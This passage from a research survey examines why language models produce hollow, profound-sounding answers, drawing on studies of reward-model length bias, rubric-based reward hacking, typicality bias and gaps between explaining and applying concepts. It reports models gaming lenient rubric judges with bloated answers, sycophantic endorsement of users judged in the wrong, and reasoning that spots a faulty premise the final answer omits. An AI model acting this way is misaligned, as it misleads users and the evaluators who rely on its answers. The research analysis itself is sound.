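A penalty for length might also replace a bias towards long answers with one towards sycophancy on moral questions. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the question.

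They also retested the method of Huang and colleagues by having corrected reward models choose the best of several answers. Across all the answers to a broad set of requests, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same request, however, the four newer reward models all ended up preferring shorter answers, and three had a stronger preference about length than before the correction. Compared with the uncorrected models, win rates for the selected answers rose in two settings and fell in two others.

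They propose judging a correction by the answers it leads to. A developer should use the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their answers, then report correctness along with any change in length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that these measurements are enough to distinguish the four outcomes. Of the 30 studies of corrections they reviewed, none reported enough to do so, and 13 didn't measure the quality of optimised answers at all.

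This remedy is harder to apply to answers that sound profound but have little content. It requires a measure of true quality, which questions judged only by preference lack. It also detects a trait being substituted for quality only if the developer thought to measure that trait, and the recommended list of traits doesn't include emptiness.

### Scoring by listed criteria

Rubrics are meant to supply the standard that open-ended questions lack by breaking quality into smaller judgements. Usually each criterion has a weight, an answer meets or misses it, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total.

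An invented rubric for the question about promises to the dead might give 3 points for saying whether the promise still binds, 3 for naming a circumstance in which it would lapse, 3 for giving a reason and 1 for a respectful tone. The plain answer about the father's house would earn at least 9 of the 10 points, while the profound-sounding answer would earn only the point for tone.

That result depends on a careful judge and suitable criteria. A lenient judge might count "the unfolding reality of our own lives" as a circumstance and raise the hollow answer's score to 0.4. If the rubric instead asked for competing values and a deeper perspective, the hollow answer might win. For a question that only preference can settle, someone's preference still determines the list of criteria.

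Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same settings and rubrics, but used GPT-4o mini as the judge for some and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B for others. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, later checked the judges' decisions.

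With the weaker judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all runs, 36% of the mistakes involved crediting a criterion the answer only partly met, 35% involved crediting something the answer left unsaid, and 29% involved accepting a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Hollow answers could gain credit in all these ways because they name large themes and leave the reader to fill in the claim.

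Even the stronger judge didn't prevent the answers from getting worse. After training on medical questions, AI judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 86% of questions. The same kind of judges, asked to assess the answers without rubrics, preferred the starting model on 78%. These are their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
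| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics, in which criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A developer can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. During training, the model satisfied more of the criteria that reward presence (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those that penalise errors or unwanted content.

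The link between the weights and the longer answers is a correlation, since the researchers didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric. They also told the judges without rubrics to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, which may have made those judges harder on long answers. But they measured both the raters and the prose, and changed only the judge between runs. With the stronger judge, medical answers became 2.8 times as long instead of 4.1 times, and overall quality fell less than half as much.

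The remaining fault, however, was excess rather than empty profundity. The longer answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones. A rubric that rewards specific statements may well discourage vagueness, but this one encouraged the model to say too much.

Developers can also make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never optimises the same list for long. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the criteria and repairs them before training starts.

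### Learning from expert edits

A developer can show a reward model how experts improve bad writing instead of describing good writing in a list. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. Both versions of each paragraph have a quality score from 1 to 10. They trained a reward model on 1,000 of the pairs to recognise the edited version and to predict the scores.

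"AI-Slop to AI-Polish?" introduces the Writing Quality Reward Model and tests it on 4,729 comparisons of writing, most of them judged by experts. The model matched the human judgment 74% of the time, compared with 61% for an older Skywork reward model and 41% for GPT-4o. In one of the paper's examples, an AI judge preferred an AI-written passage to one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, and praised the AI passage for its emotional depth.

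The new reward model may succeed partly by recognising AI text. It was almost perfect on one set of comparisons between human and AI writing, but only 67% accurate when people had written both passages. Its accuracy was 51%, no better than chance, on ordinary users' votes from Chatbot Arena. The other raters also did poorly on those votes, but the result fits the earlier evidence that experts and lay readers want different things from prose.

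Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether the reward model could improve the text readers see. They started with 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. An editing model, also trained on the experts' changes, produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers ranked that choice against the first draft and a randomly selected revision. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.58 for the reward model's choice, 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The same editing model wrote both revisions, so the gap between their ranks measures the benefit of selecting with the reward model.

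The edits probably improved polish more than content. The editing model finds weak phrases, such as clichés, purple prose and needless explanation, and replaces them one at a time. This could remove much of the profound-sounding style from the answer about promises, but replacing "irreducible tension" with "conflict" doesn't add a verdict. The writers ranked only overall quality, so their rankings can't show whether any revision added content.

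A further analysis suggests that polish has limits. The researchers asked language models to write literary passages from either short prompts of about 30 words or detailed ones of 150 to 200 words, and scored the results with an expanded version of the reward model. The models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 with short prompts. The newest models reached about 7 with detailed prompts, so some of the weakness came from having no good material of their own, but writing students working from the same details reached 8.6. These scores reflect the reward model's independent judgement less than they appear to, because every passage by an award-winning author in its additional training data had a score of 10 and every published student passage had a 7.5.

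The study measured the reward model and the text it selected, but did not train a language model on the reward model's scores. A model trained that way might learn to write with more substance, or only to avoid the phrases that experts most often cross out.

### Changing only the rater

None of these experiments shows that changing only the rater reduces hollow depth. The comparison of two judges by Mahmoud and colleagues comes closest, but it used questions with checkable facts, relied on AI judges to assess the prose, and dealt with answers that claimed too much. The variation on the simulated shop changed only what the customer knew, but it has no figures for empty rhetoric.

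The length corrections are the clearest evidence that a better rater can change a model's prose, but they would not necessarily give it more substance. If the profound-sounding answer about promises were cut to its last sentence, it would be 80% shorter, but the daughter still wouldn't know whether she may sell the house.

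## Other explanations: first training, missing understanding and lack of a check

Raters' taste may not fully explain why models write answers that sound profound but say little. The rest could come from a model's first training, its failure to understand the question, or the lack of any check on what it writes.

### A preference for familiar text

People have written a great deal about death, duty and meaning in sermons, eulogies and self-help books. A base model learns to continue text as those authors would, so it may answer a solemn question in solemn prose before any rater has scored its output. Raters who prefer familiar writing could then strengthen the habit, even if they don't like ornament.

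Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people like text better, and believe it more readily, when it is easy to process. They use the bias to explain why trained models repeat themselves, for example by telling the same joke about a mugged coffee five times in a row. In their account,

score = merit + α × typicality

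where typicality is the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives to the answer.

The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public collection in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another. These estimates imply that when two answers differ in typicality by one standard deviation, people find the more typical one more helpful about 59% of the time.

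However, a rambling answer can be as correct as a clear one and still be both less probable and less helpful. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had this problem when they tried to produce less predictable stories of the same quality. More random sampling produced a story in which a river is missing from a map although it "hasn't existed for centuries". They read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. Part of α may therefore reflect a reasonable dislike of incoherence.

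The size of the effect also needs care. Putting the score into the earlier formula for training gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(merit / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α = 0.57 from the average log probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens and β = 0.1, the matching γ is only 1.06, so an answer that was twice as likely as another equally good answer becomes 2.1 times as likely. Using 0.57 without this correction gives a γ of 6.7 and makes the same answer about 100 times as likely, which would reduce almost any model to stock answers. Larger differences in typicality still have a large effect. Two answers one standard deviation apart in typicality differ by about 0.35 points, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more typical one by 33. The estimate therefore implies a strong pull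 toward familiar wording, though much less than a collapse onto one answer.

Other researchers dispute that familiarity is what narrows models' writing. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which they argue gives too much weight to majority opinions. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports an experiment in which preference training did not collapse the variety of a Llama 3.1 model's answers, and sometimes increased it. But that model had already been through Meta's own training, so most of the narrowing may have happened earlier.

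A preference for typical text also explains the vocabulary evidence poorly, since a rater who liked only familiar wording would have discouraged GPT-4o's overuse of words like "tapestry".

### What base models write

If first training fully explained hollow answers, base models would already write them. Base models only continue text, so Nik Khah and Bahreini placed each request after the words "Writing prompt" and ended with "Response" to make a story the natural continuation. They used ten prompts, including one for a very short story about the last phone call ever made. Two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, wrote 20 stories per prompt at each stage of their training.

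One base-model story, about a museum, repeated its prompt and broke off at "I wish". Readers would hardly mistake this unfinished story for a profound one.

The researchers measured how surprising each story was to a base model from the other family. Stories from models that had learned to imitate sample answers were 9% less surprising than the base model's in OLMo-2 and 25% less in Zephyr. After preference training the figures were 7% and 24%, so preference training added nothing to the shift. But the stories written after preference training were much more familiar to OLMo-2's finished model than the ones from before it, which suggests that the writing moved toward the family's own style and away from what any model would predict.

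The same models also judged each other's stories. If training gave a model the same taste as a judge that it showed as a writer, its preference for predictable stories should have grown. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data are consistent with growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred the predictable story, so some of a judge's taste may come from its first training.

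Another result supports the first-training explanation more directly. Nik Khah and Bahreini told Zephyr's finished model to write stories that would be improbable by its own estimate. It wrote about apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms, and these stories were no less predictable than its ordinary ones. A model may have learned to answer requests for something unusual with grand subject matter.

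*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), however, cites research in which models with further training did worse than base models at open-ended creativity. Base Llama models also use abstract nouns at close to the human rate. None of these studies measured how many specific claims base models make when answering ethical questions. Short stories by small models are a weak substitute, because a story can be good without claiming anything.

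### Correct definitions, failed applications

A hollow answer often reads like a definition that nobody has applied to the question. "True integrity lies in navigating this dialectic" offers the daughter a supposed definition of integrity but nothing about the house. Perhaps the model can't go further because it has learned how people talk about integrity but not how to use the idea.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a gap between explaining a concept and applying it. They named it after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymes, it correctly answers that it doesn't.

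"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example under given constraints or to edit one. They were also wrong about 27% of the time when sorting true examples from false ones. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 means guessing.

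The comparison with people is weak because Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human who understood the definition would fail in this way, but they didn't test any humans. A forum reply, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions for exams all the time. It also says that the scaling inflates the figures, and halves all of them. In the main test, however, only the sorting figure had been doubled, so the others shouldn't have been halved.

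The study also asked models to judge their own examples. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, but the rate was 32% for GPT-4o and below 2% for o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering. Some of the incoherence may therefore be limited to older models without this training.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) still found a gap in newer models between solving a puzzle and passing other tests of its rule. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Models also had to write the rule as a program, sort valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the ordinary puzzles. For the five models tested, the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five extra tests was 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary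 score.

Much of that drop comes from requiring the model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. In a fairer comparison, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test, and gave it either five different tests or the same test five times. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with different tests and 20.2% with repeated ones, so varying the tests added about 5 percentage points to the failure rate.

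They also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program and then made a mistake on another test, the mistake agreed with the program only 21% of the time. That low rate is nearly guaranteed by definition, because an answer that agreed with a fully correct program would not be a mistake. Writing the program was among the hardest of the five tests, which is more telling. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models defined concepts easily, but those definitions only had to read well.

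A model that fails to apply an idea may still be able to apply it. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognised people's mental states 99.4% of the time on one set of questions but applied that knowledge correctly only 27.5% of the time. Changes to the procedure closed part of the gap, so the model had some ability that it wasn't using.

### How one model represents profound sentences

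*Mapping 'Profundity' in LLMs*, a small student project by Finn Charlotte Thomas (2026), tested whether a model internally distinguishes profound from pseudo-profound sentences. Thomas collected 600 statements: 200 quotations from well-known authors, 200 pseudo-profound sentences from a template program, and 200 mundane remarks such as "Potted plants wilt without regular watering and sunlight". The base model of Llama-3 8B converts each statement into a list of 4,096 numbers. A simple classifier used those numbers to sort the statements into the three groups with 98% accuracy.

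The classifier may have learned to tell famous authors' writing from template-generated text, rather than wisdom from nonsense. Thomas acknowledges that differences in rhythm and literary style could explain some of the separation. When the 4,096 numbers were compressed to three, the statements differed mainly in how concrete their language was (a correlation of 0.66). Profound and pseudo-profound statements lay close together because both are abstract.

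Thomas then asked the chat version of the model to rate how similar pairs of statements were, and the groups overlapped more. The project report suggests that training on human feedback may blur the distinction. The comparison can't establish this, because one result comes from a model's internal numbers and the other from prompted ratings. The project tested one small model family and collected no similarity judgements from people.

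The earlier experiment in which a few examples of nonsense corrected GPT-4's profundity ratings points away from a complete lack of understanding.

### What happens when answers can be checked

The last explanation is that open-ended answers lack a reliable check. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, a model can learn from its mistakes in math because an answer is either right or wrong. No such test exists for a question about a promise to the dead, so an empty answer isn't marked wrong.

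Progress in mathematics makes this explanation attractive. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard problems whose answers a program can verify. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score rose from 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3, to 40.7% over the forecast period. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, as Benjamin Todd reported that October in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the same month OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, three of which it later withdrew, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*.

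Models can do badly where nothing checks their answers, even when models from the same period do well in mathematics. In the tests reported in March 2026, GPT-5.4 rated literary nonsense above plain sentences. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how a mathematician then got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result.

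The Erdős answer was itself much stronger on correctness, which can be checked, than on clarity, which can't. The argument was correct, but mathematicians had to extract its key parts from a long transcript and rewrite them, according to Cal Newport, whom Marcus quotes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*.

So models can learn to produce substance when a procedure can test for it. This doesn't show that they already have the same ability on questions of meaning and only need a check to bring it out, because those questions differ from testable ones in several other ways.

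One explanation is effort. OpenAI's model used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found, while a chatbot usually answers a question about grief in seconds. The companies also train heavily on mathematics, a focus Newport compares to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight. The written record differs too, because a sermon need not make a definite claim in nearly every line, as a textbook proof does.

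Selection is another possible explanation. Without a check, readers see the hollow answers along with the good ones, while a check can make published answers look far better even if the model learned nothing from it. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from attempts at about 4,000 problems. When the company announced ten solved problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown said it had tried other major problems without success, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 100 attempts. With a reliable checker, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one valid proof, but a reader who sees a single unchecked attempt has only a 1% chance of seeing one.

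Open-ended questions may also differ in kind from mathematical ones. FrontierMath accepts only answers that are easy to state exactly, such as a whole number, and *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that such problems call for different skills from proofs. The proofs of 2026 largely resolve that doubt for mathematics, but the answer to a moral question is neither a number nor a proof. Even in mathematics, researchers interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* said that solving open problems is only part of what they value.

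A fair comparison would give the same model both kinds of question, with equal time and the same number of attempts. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows why the model should stay the same. Three reasoning models scored below ordinary chat models on what the study calls warm restraint, which made reasoning look harmful. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the same models with reasoning on and off.

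### Why the explanations overlap

These explanations are hard to separate, partly because a rater can go wrong for the same reasons as a writer. In the earlier formula, w is the weight a rater gives to substance. An AI judge could have a low w because it detects that an answer is empty but barely lowers the score, or because it can't detect the emptiness. The scores would be identical in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish taste from a failure of understanding.

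The problem is worst when a model is graded by itself or by a closely related model, as in the training that DeepSeek describes for its V4 models. Suppose that neither the writer nor the judge can work out when a promise to the dead lapses. The writer leaves that part out, and the judge does not detect the omission. Mancoridis and colleagues make a similar point about their automatic test, in which models graded their own answers. The test counts only disagreements, so it misses every error that the writer and the judge share.

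A judge might still be able to assess answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet its verdicts on answers agreed with those of a much stronger model 95.3% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a critic needs only one counterexample. This advantage may not carry over to empty answers, which make no claim that a counterexample could refute.

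The first-training explanation also overlaps with the explanation based on raters' taste. Typicality bias needs both a base model that uses stock phrases and raters who like them. Removing either might remove most of the problem, so the shares attributed to the two causes could add up to more than 100%.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Researchers can test a model separately as a writer and as a judge. For the first test, they could tell it to include a verdict, an exception and a reason in its answer, and have experts check whether it does. For the second, they could show it pairs of answers, one substantive and one empty, warn it that some answers are empty, and ask which is which.

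| Writes a substantive answer when told to | Spots empty answers when warned | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Habit or reward: it can do better but doesn't by default |
| No | Yes | It can recognise substance but not produce it |
| Yes | No | It is unreliable as a judge, and training on its verdicts may teach emptiness |
| No | No | Missing understanding |

A model could pass the writing test by filling in the requested parts mechanically. Follow-up cases would help expose this. If the model's answer is that the promise lapses when keeping it would defeat the father's purpose, a tester could ask what follows if the daughter is only short of money for a month, or if the father wanted the house kept for its own sake. The new answers should be consistent with the reason the model gave.

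When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also check whether it understood something that it left out of its answer. *RPCBench* (2026) examined 31,172 responses to requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of them, about a fifth, the model identified a faulty premise in its reasoning but never mentioned it in the final answer. If a model worked out in its reasoning when a promise lapses, but offered only "irreducible tension" in its answer, missing understanding would be a poor explanation.

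For a model in the first row of the table, habit and reward are both still possible explanations. First training would be the main source if the base model already wrote hollow answers to the same questions as often as the finished model. The paired training runs proposed earlier, with and without the suspected reward, would show how much the rater adds. A third run could test whether the lack of a check matters by keeping the original rater but rewarding an answer only if it also settled the follow-up cases consistently.
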